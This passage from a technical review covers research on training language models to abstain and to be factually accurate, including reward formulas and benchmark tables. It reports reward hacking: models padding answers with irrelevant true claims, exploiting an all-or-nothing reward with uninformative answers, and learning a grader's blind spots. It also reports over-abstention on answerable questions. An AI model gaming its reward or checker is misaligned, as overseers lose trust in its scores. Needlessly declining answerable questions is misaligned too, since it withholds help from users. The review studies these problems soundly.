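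Other Muse Spark documents focus on different subjects. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control for a version that uses several agents to reason for longer. In its announcement of Muse Spark 1.2, released in August 2026, Meta said it had used much more computing power to train the model on coding tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

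## Does training a model to abstain on what it does not know work?

Models that learn to abstain give fewer false answers, but also fewer correct ones. How many correct answers they lose depends on how the developer decides which questions count as unknown, and Meta's account of Llama 3 omits most of the details of how it decided. Independent researchers have tested several methods on open models and public datasets, so others can repeat their experiments.

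### Splitting questions into known and unknown

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried a simple version of the idea in *R-Tuning*, before Llama 3 came out. They asked a base model each training question once and counted the question as known if the answer matched the reference, and as unknown otherwise. In one variant, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known", left the other answers alone, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Llama 3's probe adds repeated sampling and a check for whether each answer is informative.

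The table gives their results for LLaMA 13B, converted to counts per 1,000 test questions. The questions come from ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as a person's country of citizenship.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 415 | 585 | 0 | 42% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 665 | 335 | 0 | 67% |
| Trained to abstain | 383 | 57 | 560 | 87% |

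Training the model to abstain raised its precision, the share of given answers that are right, by 20 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The model gave 278 fewer wrong answers, but also 282 fewer right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the abstaining model scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1 point. This training might suit a medical reference tool, but probably not uses where a wrong answer does little harm.

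The trade-off was better on kinds of facts that were missing from the training data. On these, the abstaining model avoided 510 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and lost 189 right ones. It was better mostly because the ordinary model got more of these questions wrong.

In their main version, Zhang and colleagues kept every reference answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Users see an answer either way, but the model still trains on answers it doesn't know, which is what Schulman warned against. They also tried labelling questions without reference answers, by asking the model each question ten times and marking the half with the least consistent answers as unsure. This ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original labels did in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU. For simple facts, inconsistent answers may therefore be nearly as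 good a sign of ignorance as wrong ones.

### Keeping the parts of an answer that are right

When answers are long, a model that must either answer in full or abstain withholds a lot of correct information. If it would get five facts about a person right and invent a sixth, declining to write the biography also leaves out the five correct facts. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to give the part they can get right and leave out the rest. Some of the authors worked at Meta and most of the experiments use Llama 3, but the paper does not describe how Meta trained its released models.

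The method, HALT, builds each training example in four steps:

1. The base model answers a prompt five times, after seeing four solved examples.
2. The researchers choose one of the five answers and split it into fragments, such as single facts or steps of a solution.
3. Llama 3 405B judges the fragments against a reference, which is the person's Wikipedia article for biographies and a worked solution for other tasks.
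4. For biographies, the researchers delete the wrong facts. For mathematics, medicine and coding, where later steps depend on earlier ones, they cut everything from the first wrong step onwards and write "Unsure from here".

The answer chosen in step 2 determines how cautious the model becomes. The researchers rank the five answers by the share of fragments that are right, and a setting called α determines which one is used. A low α picks a less accurate answer, so less of it remains after step 4 and the model learns to stop earlier. In one example, the question is what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills. At α = 0.4, the training answer gives only the triangle's area. At 0.6 it also includes the rectangle's area, and at 0.8 it includes the correct final answer of one half.

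Anyone repeating the work would have to resolve an inconsistency in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*. Under the paper's formula, those three settings pick the second, third and fourth worst of five answers, but according to the text, the researchers discarded the two worst and used the other three.

The researchers also report error rates for the judge, which they measured by labelling 300 answers by hand for each task and comparing their labels with the judge's.

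| Task | How they split answers | Fragments per answer | Judge's average error, in fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | With a fact-extraction model | 9.6 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | With Llama 3 405B | 5.5 | 0.63 |
| Medicine | At full stops | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Coding | Line by line | 7.9 | 1.14 |

The judge is therefore off by about 3% of the fragments in a biography but nearly 15% in a piece of code. The biography figure is the closest available guide to how well Llama 3 could have judged factual answers against a snippet in Meta's probe, although Meta used different prompts and questions.

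For their main result, the researchers trained one Llama 3 70B model on an equal mix of the four tasks at the most cautious setting. On average, 87% of the fragments in its answers were right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was only 25%. The abstract's figure of 53% is this completeness as a share of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's, which implies that the ordinary model's completeness was about 47%.

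Based on these averages, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the ordinary model gives about 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model gives about 25 right and 4 wrong. This is a much better trade-off than in the ParaRel example, but the user still gets only about a quarter of a full answer.

The gain varies by task. The researchers use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, which is high only if both are high. For Llama 3 70B, HALT raised F1 on biographies from 0.26 to 0.33. The score stayed at 0.68 in mathematics, barely changed in medicine (from 0.80 to 0.81), and fell slightly in coding (from 0.44 to 0.41). An earlier method that either answers in full or declines scored only 0.19 in coding, where a single bad line can spoil an otherwise useful program.

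To check that HALT did more than shorten answers, the researchers trained models on answers with fragments cut from the end at random. These models did as well as HALT in medicine (0.82) but scored only 0.12 on biographies. Knowing which facts to drop matters for biographies, many of which are about obscure people. When the base model was prompted with a few examples and wrote biographies, only 31% of its facts were right.

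The researchers also tested whether HALT made the model's answers worse overall. Another model compared the HALT-trained model's answers with the base model's on 578 prompts, and the HALT-trained model won 50.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This average combines a 66% win rate on biographies with rates of 42% to 45% on the other tasks. All the prompts came from the four datasets used in HALT training, so the test can't show whether the model also became more hesitant on other tasks, such as writing a letter.

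A variant of HALT avoids much of the loss by marking doubtful fragments "Unsure" and leaving them in. On mathematics, medicine and coding, the unmarked parts were about as accurate as HALT's normal answers, and the full answers were about as complete as those after ordinary fine-tuning. In code, this lets a programmer check a doubtful line instead of writing a missing one from scratch. The researchers didn't try the variant on biographies, because a model can add an unlimited number of doubtful facts about a person.

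### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods use right and wrong answers to judge what a model knows, but a model can also guess correctly, which is easy to see with multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues included a small model, OpenLLaMA 3B, that got 21% of its MMLU test questions right before fine-tuning, when guessing among four options would get 25%. Most of its "known" training questions were presumably lucky guesses too. After training to abstain, it answered only 6% of the test questions and got 22% of those right, still no better than guessing.

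An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that lucky guesses and badly formatted answers cause problems for larger models too. They look for questions where the model's internal state gives no clear sign of whether it will answer correctly, but they don't count how often lucky guesses or badly formatted answers occur.

They first put 10,000 trivia questions to a model and fit a simple classifier that predicts, from the model's internal state x just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. The classifier draws a flat boundary between the two groups. The distance of a new question from that boundary is

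d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the numbers the classifier has learned. The researchers keep the quarter of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary. They train the model to answer those on the "right" side and say "I don't know" to those on the other.

The classifier did little better than chance close to the boundary. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on different sets of questions to see whether this matters for training. Their score combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right with how well it declines questions it originally got wrong.

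| Training questions | Score on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random, labelled from the model's accuracy | 75.0 |
| Ten answers sampled, all right or all wrong | 76.2 |
| Farthest quarter from the boundary | 77.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 |

Removing unclear questions helps, but the scores span less than five points. Sampling ten answers, the method closest to what Meta did for Llama 3, gave about half of the best improvement without access to the model's internals. It also beat a version of the classifier that used the model's state after answering, which scored 75.6. On this evidence, noisy labels are a real but fairly small problem for a model that knows a good deal about the subject.

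However, the test may understate the noise. It counts a question as known if the original model answered it correctly, so it mislabels lucky guesses as known, just as the training data does. A model therefore loses points for sensibly declining a question that the original model guessed right.

### Declining too much

Over-abstention is a larger problem. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

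The first arises when similar questions get opposite labels. A model might say "Chicago" both when asked which city has O'Hare airport and when asked which city has Chicago Rockford airport. Only the first answer is right, so the model is trained to answer the O'Hare question and decline the other. Because the questions are so similar, the model may decline both.

The second conflict arises because the labels describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B briefly on questions it already answered well. It then improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had initially given the right answer a probability below 0.5. An "I don't know" label on such a question may be out of date before training ends.

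The CRaFT method tries to remove both conflicts. It first runs the brief training and drops any unknown question on which the model improves. It then keeps the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that it answers least consistently. This tends to leave out questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer, and users would probably find those errors the hardest to spot.

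The next table shows how fine-tuning changed the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. All the fine-tuning data came from TriviaQA, so the Natural Questions results show whether the behaviour carries over to a different dataset.

| Version of the model | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
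| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% | 21.0% | 48.5% | 30.5% |
| Known/unknown split | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

On TriviaQA, the simple split more than halved the wrong answers but also removed about a third of the right ones. CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention, but models trained with it declined even more questions. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT led to fewer right answers than the simple split in seven of eight comparisons. The largest drop was for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, where right answers fell from 63.9% with the simple split to 53.3% with CRaFT, and wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%.

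Zhu and colleagues still count this as an improvement because their score charges for errors. It simplifies to

score = right − (R₀ / W₀) · wrong

where R₀ and W₀ are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA a wrong answer therefore costs 2 points, and CRaFT scores 21.5 against 18.8 for the simple split. CRaFT is better at choosing which questions to decline, in other words, but a developer who mainly wants to keep right answers would prefer the simple split.

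Some of the abstention also comes from the mix of training examples. In both methods, Zhu and colleagues trained on four "I don't know" examples for every answered question. An and colleagues tested the effect of the mix by varying the share of examples with real answers from 20% to 80% in a training set of 20,000. As the share rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. No mix eliminated both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions, and they conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't.

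### Carrying abstention over to other questions

The Natural Questions results are much worse than those on TriviaQA. After training on the known/unknown split, the model gave 43% as many right answers and 43% as many wrong answers as the released model, the same result as declining 57% of the questions at random. CRaFT was barely better. The released model, when told to say "I don't know" if unsure, gave more right answers than either training method produced, and a higher share of its answers were right.

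Fine-tuning itself caused part of this loss. Training on the same source of questions with their real answers cut correct answers on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 21.0%. The known/unknown split raised precision from that model's 30% to 40%, but this gain only repaired damage that fine-tuning had caused.

Abstention training can also make a model decline questions when it has been given the answer. An and colleagues gave their models documents that contained the answer to each question. Without abstention training, a model answered 71% correctly and 29% incorrectly. After training on trivia questions simply split into known and unknown, it answered 61% correctly and 12% incorrectly, and declined the other 27%. A model trained with one version of their own method declined 35%. This is a risk for any assistant that uses search, because training on questions answered from memory may teach it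 to decline even when the text it retrieves contains the answer.

Questions about things that don't exist are easier for models to decline. Llama 3 8B, trained on the same kind of split, declined 98% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78% when only prompted to abstain. This is encouraging for Llama 3's probe, which has no such questions in its data. But Qwen3 8B declined only 78%, and the test had no answerable questions, so it couldn't show whether either model declines too readily.

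Transfer in the other direction looks weaker. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) trained models on questions that combine a real term with an invented one. They checked the invented terms against three search engines and a large collection of training text. The right response explains the real term and says that the other doesn't seem to exist. It is the same for every model, as with Google's false-premise questions for Gemini.

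The experiment is also an unusually thorough ablation. The researchers replaced 12.9% of a general training mixture with their dataset, HypoTermInstruct, and kept the total size the same. They compared four models trained with and without the dataset under 100 training settings, for a total of 800 runs.

| Model | Median change on invented terms | Median change in factual accuracy of biographies |
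|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 points | +0.39 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 |

The gains on biographies are consistent but all below one point. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel take them as evidence that the models learned a general ability to recognise gaps in their knowledge. But Gemma improved greatly on invented terms and hardly at all on real people, which suggests that it mostly learned to spot unfamiliar names. Training on non-existent terms gives a model little practice at recognising which details it doesn't know about a person it has heard of, such as the title of their dissertation.

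Training on HypoTermInstruct did little harm. The rate at which models explicitly said they did not know a real term rose by less than 2 points, and they became slightly more likely to address the real terms in a question. MMLU scores fell by about 0.3 points. Safety scores fell by about 2 points for the base models, perhaps because the new examples displaced others in the training mixture.

### How often released models decline

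Before any further training, Llama 3 8B never abstained on TriviaQA or Natural Questions when Zhu and colleagues used an ordinary question-answering prompt, even though most of its answers to Natural Questions were wrong. Meta released this model in April 2024, three months before it published the report describing the knowledge probe, so the probe may not have been part of the model's training. The model could abstain when told to, but it did not do so by default.

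In work published in March 2026, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested 15 models on questions that included an invented term and a real one. The highest score was only 20.7%, for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the lowest was 0.3%, for Gemma 3 1B. The test is strict. An answer has to mention both terms, say that the invented one doesn't exist and accept the real one, so a bare "I don't know" fails. Even so, the low scores suggest that whatever abstention training these models had did not prepare them well for plausible invented terms.

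### The case for using knowledge better

Some researchers would rather train models to retrieve the facts they have stored than to abstain. In their view, many wrong answers occur because the model fails to retrieve a stored fact, and an "I don't know" label trains it to abstain instead of retrieving that fact.

The ParaRel results give this argument some support. Ordinary fine-tuning took LLaMA 13B from 415 right answers per 1,000 to 665. Part of that gain may come from learning the expected format, or which answers are common for each kind of question, but some of the facts were probably already in the model. Labels based on a single attempt before fine-tuning would have marked many of those facts as unknown. The improvement that Zhu and colleagues saw after brief training also supports the argument, as does Gekhman and colleagues' finding that facts a model sometimes gets right make the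 best training examples.

The fine-tuned LLaMA 13B still gave 335 wrong answers per 1,000, though, and training a model to recall facts better cannot retrieve a dissertation title it never learned. A developer can also both improve recall and teach abstention, by first training the model on facts it partly knows and only then measuring which questions it still gets wrong. CRaFT comes close to this but discards the questions on which the model improves. A natural next experiment would be to train on the correct answers to those questions instead.

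## How is a reward for factual accuracy built?

Research on abstention mostly uses short questions, which a model gets right, gets wrong or declines to answer. A longer answer, such as a biography, can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for the whole answer. Google gave factuality its own score in Gemini's reward model but didn't explain how it calculated the score. Research papers do give formulas. Meta employees co-wrote several of these papers, which describe experiments on open models, not how Meta trains its products.

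One answer to a question might make four claims, all correct, while another makes twenty, of which eighteen are correct. Many readers would prefer the longer answer because it contains 14 more correct facts, unless its two errors were serious. Published rewards differ in which answer they would score higher.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its precision:

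precision = supported claims / all claims

FActScore scores claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims each, and on average 58% of those claims were supported.

In the example, the short answer scores 100% and the long one 90%. Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, and their average also excludes any biography a model declines to write. ChatGPT declined 14%, which probably raised its score, because its precision fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones.

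These gaps matter more when precision is used as a reward. Claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the start, so a model can raise its precision by writing shorter biographies.

### Preference pairs from factuality scores

Early work used factual accuracy scores to build preference pairs. The FactTune method, from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), samples several answers to each prompt and scores them all. One version scores answers against a reference text, and another uses the model's own confidence. The method then marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, so ten answers give up to 45 pairs without human labelling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs.

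FactTune would rank the four-claim answer higher, and DPO would make the whole twenty-claim answer less likely, including its eighteen correct claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by checking each sentence and training the model only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. The model would learn to avoid the two errors and keep the correct claims, though a sentence that mixes true and false claims would still be a problem.

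Meta's *FLAME* (2024) applies factuality-aware training to both SFT and DPO. In one ablation, adding DPO raised the number of correct claims per biography from 19.9 to 23.7, but also raised the number of wrong claims from 19.5 to 30.3. The models wrote longer answers after DPO, so a preference for factual answers doesn't always make a model terse, and may compete with a preference for fuller ones.

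Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, address a different problem, which is that the labels in ordinary preference data sometimes favour the false answer. Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then minimises

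−log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh)), where Δh = h_l − h_w

Here m is DPO's usual margin, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Δh is 1 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. With F-DPO's setting of λ = 100, the training signal from a pair with Δh = 1 falls to half strength when m reaches 100, compared with 0 in ordinary DPO.

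The researchers started from Skywork, a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini label the answers and added synthetic hallucinations, producing a set of 45,000 pairs. They tested seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, measuring the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Ordinary DPO raised this share in five of the seven models. F-DPO reduced it from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3 8B, where ordinary DPO reduced it to 30.2%. But F-DPO raised it from 9.8% to 11.6% for Gemma 2 2B, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the base models is too strong.

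GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning which errors it misses. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's grades and human ones. They also found that Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on this judge.

A yes-or-no label is crude for long answers. If GPT-4o-mini marks the twenty-claim answer as hallucinated because of its two errors, F-DPO will prefer the four-claim answer even if every human labeller chose the longer one.

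### Adding detail and relevance

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so it has more chances to produce ones that exploit gaps in the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such padding raises precision. If an answer has 18 correct claims out of 20, adding 20 obvious truths raises its precision from 90% to 95%.

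Their reward for an answer with F correct claims out of T is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0]

An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. For other answers, the reward has three terms. The first is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. The third rewards relevance and general quality.

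| Reward, before the relevance term | 4 of 4 right | 18 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | **1.00** | 0.90 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.80 | **0.86** |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.82 | **0.89** |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 0.96 | **1.15** |

The extra 1 in the denominator alone reverses the ranking, but it helps only against very short answers. An answer with seven claims, all correct, would score 0.875 on the first term and beat the long answer again. It would still win with λ = 0.01 but not with λ = 0.1.

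The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 synthetic questions, using 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. In the next table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
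| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision would have ranked first on factuality scores alone, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The model had learned to include general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

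Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that a precision reward makes answers much shorter, but the model trained on precision alone gave more correct claims than the original model. The extra 1 in the denominator may have prevented the shortening. They set λ to 0 in their main model, which removes the detail term.

Offline training, using SFT followed by DPO, reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but did worse on quality, with a win rate of only 37.8%. The team credits both online training and the new reward for the difference. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about a third of the gap comes from training online and the rest from the relevance term.

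### Giving no credit for a partly correct answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, take almost the opposite approach. Their reward compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages:

r = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction, otherwise 0

The short answer gets 1 and the long one gets 0. Padding no longer helps, because twenty extra true claims can't offset two errors. But this reward encourages brevity more than plain precision does. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, expected precision is 95% at any length, but the chance of an answer with no errors falls from 81% with four claims to 36% with twenty.

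"I don't know" also gets a reward of 1, since it contradicts nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, which is never more than 1, so a model guided only by the reward should always abstain. The penalty β for drifting from the starting model keeps it answering. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 in an ablation, the model exploited the reward with short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 stopped this. They still used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion one, so the right value probably depends on the model.

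Qwen3 models were trained on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This table gives the results for Qwen3 8B. AlpacaEval uses a model to judge general answer quality.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
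| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of claims right | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

After all-or-nothing training, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because it dropped incorrect claims. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things, the researchers' figures work out as follows for every 100 questions.

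| Qwen3 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| After training | 18 | 27 | 55 |

The model avoided 44 wrong answers and lost about two right ones. On ParaRel, R-Tuning lost roughly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, though that test used a different model and easier questions.

Two details make the comparison with the claim-by-claim reward less decisive. The researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the model kept its other skills. Their claim-by-claim baseline also seems to reward accuracy alone, without the relevance term that solved much of the same problem for Llama.

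A checker that looks for contradictions can also miss fabrications. If none of the retrieved pages mentions the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, an invented title contradicts nothing and gets full reward. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than three retrieved pages, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the remaining pages can still omit details.

### Three values for short answers

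Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, separate abstentions from right answers. A right answer gets 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The expected reward for answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

which is positive when p is above 0.5. The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure, as in Kalai and colleagues' general rule when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. The reward applies to a whole short answer. If a strict judge used it on the longer example, the four-claim answer would get 1 and the twenty-claim answer −1.

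If an abstention gets a reward of *a* instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > *a*, so the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with search results.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
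| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour changed in the direction the algebra predicts. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2.

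Wei and colleagues train with GRPO and say that abstaining is at a disadvantage whenever the group of answers to a question contains a right one. But by their formula, an abstention scores below the group's average only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. With one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.625, which is below the abstention's reward of 0. Training therefore makes the abstention more likely, which is sensible for a question that the model usually gets wrong.

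They trained only on CRAG and tested on it and three other sets of questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with search results | Wrong, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reward of 1 or −1, abstaining gets −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
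| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

When answering from memory, the model trained with three reward values gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained on "I don't know" labels. However, those labels may have been used too rarely, because the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question and applied the label only if every one was wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time would avoid the label more than nine times out of ten.

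They also tried adding these labels to the reward, so that the model earned 1 for abstaining on questions it supposedly couldn't answer. This slightly lowered the average score. They attribute the drop to the labels describing the model as it was before training, the same problem that Zhu and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A reasoning model can reach the right answer through working that misreads its source. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* by Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), a small DeepSeek reasoning model gave answers faithful to a supplied news article 67% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were free of unfaithful sentences. The researchers' method, FaithRL, scores every sentence of the reasoning against the supplied text:

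- If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.
- If the final answer is right, an unfaithful sentence gets −1.
- If the final answer is right, a faithful sentence gets 1, minus 0.2 for each time the model has returned to the same earlier point, down to a minimum of 0.

Another penalty applies to repeated phrases. Both penalties are meant to stop a model from collecting rewards by restating true things that add nothing. With the Northgate Library notice, it could keep repeating that the library closes on 3 June, but by the fifth repeat the sentence would earn no reward.

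If the claims in the running example were steps towards a right answer, the longer chain would keep credit for eighteen of them and lose it for two, so training would discourage only the sentences that contain the errors.

FaithRL also cuts a chain at its first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from that point. Training then compares the two chains, which share the same beginning. These restarts seem to matter more than the sentence scores. Across five test sets, the full method raised the DeepSeek model's answer faithfulness from 66.2% to 79.8%, but without the restarts it reached only 67.2%.

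Nie and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,000 examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so. For Qwen3 1.7B, it lowered answer faithfulness from 90.1% to 81.8%, while FaithRL raised it to 91.5%. FaithRL's result suggests a possible remedy for the false claims that Atmakuru and Goyal found models memorising from their own reasoning, although those claims were about the world and FaithRL checks sentences against a supplied text.

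### Does training on mathematics and code increase fabrication?

Developers train reasoning models mainly with verifiable rewards for mathematics and programming. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that this makes the models less factual. On their six tests, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The gap was larger between QwQ 32B (38.3%) and Qwen2.5 32B (51.4%).

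QwQ made more correct claims than Qwen2.5, so some of its errors could come from attempting more claims. That can't explain DeepSeek-R1's result, because R1 made fewer correct claims than V3 and a higher share of its claims were wrong. Still, these are finished models that may differ in much more than their mathematics training.

Experiments with a single model support part of the suspicion. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only right answers, Llama's wrong answers from memory rose from 53.1% to 63.3%, because the model stopped abstaining. The training used factual questions, so this shows the effect of giving no credit for abstaining, not the effect of training on mathematics. With search results available, the same reward reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%. A model can use search results to correct many of its mistakes, whereas from memory it can often only guess.

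Other evidence suggests that reasoning and factuality can coexist. Qwen3 8B was already a reasoning model when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained it to be more factual, and its mathematics and coding scores held steady or rose slightly. Llama's score on school mathematics also rose slightly after training with the three-valued reward, from 83.0% to 84.6%. But these results show how factuality training affects mathematics, and the suspicion is about how mathematics training affects factuality.

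Current evidence clearly shows that right-or-wrong rewards can increase guessing, but the claim that training on mathematics does so rests on comparisons between different models. A fair test would train one model on mathematics and code alone and measure its factual precision before and after.

### The cost and accuracy of checking

Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to check one biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed to check about 16,000 answers during reinforcement learning (roughly 4,000 prompts with four answers each), which would have cost about $64,000 at that price. They used an automatic checker, VeriScore, which originally took two minutes per answer, or about three weeks to check them all one at a time. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running searches and checks in parallel. The checker still occupied 32 high-end GPUs, as many as the training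 itself.

Other designs prepare reference material in advance. Chen, Asai and colleagues downloaded up to ten web pages per prompt before training and checked each answer in one pass, which was two to four times faster than checking claim by claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws up a checklist of facts for each question beforehand. It also penalises excessive length, the opposite of a bonus for detail.

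Min and colleagues report that their automatic checker estimates a model's overall score with an error rate below 2%. That score averages over many answers, so mistakes on individual claims can cancel out, which they don't when each answer gets its own reward. Human checkers also make mistakes. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model, and when the researchers examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, 10% were annotation errors.

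Training can also teach a model to score well with a particular checker without making it more accurate. To limit this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models inside VeriScore for training and testing, but they did not have people verify the final answers because of the cost. Wei and colleagues regraded their CRAG results with three different judge models and found rates of wrong answers between 18% and 20%.

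A checker that rejects too many right answers can ruin the training altogether. Suppose it marks a share e of right answers as wrong. Under the three-valued reward, answering then pays only if

p > 1 / (2 · (1 − e))

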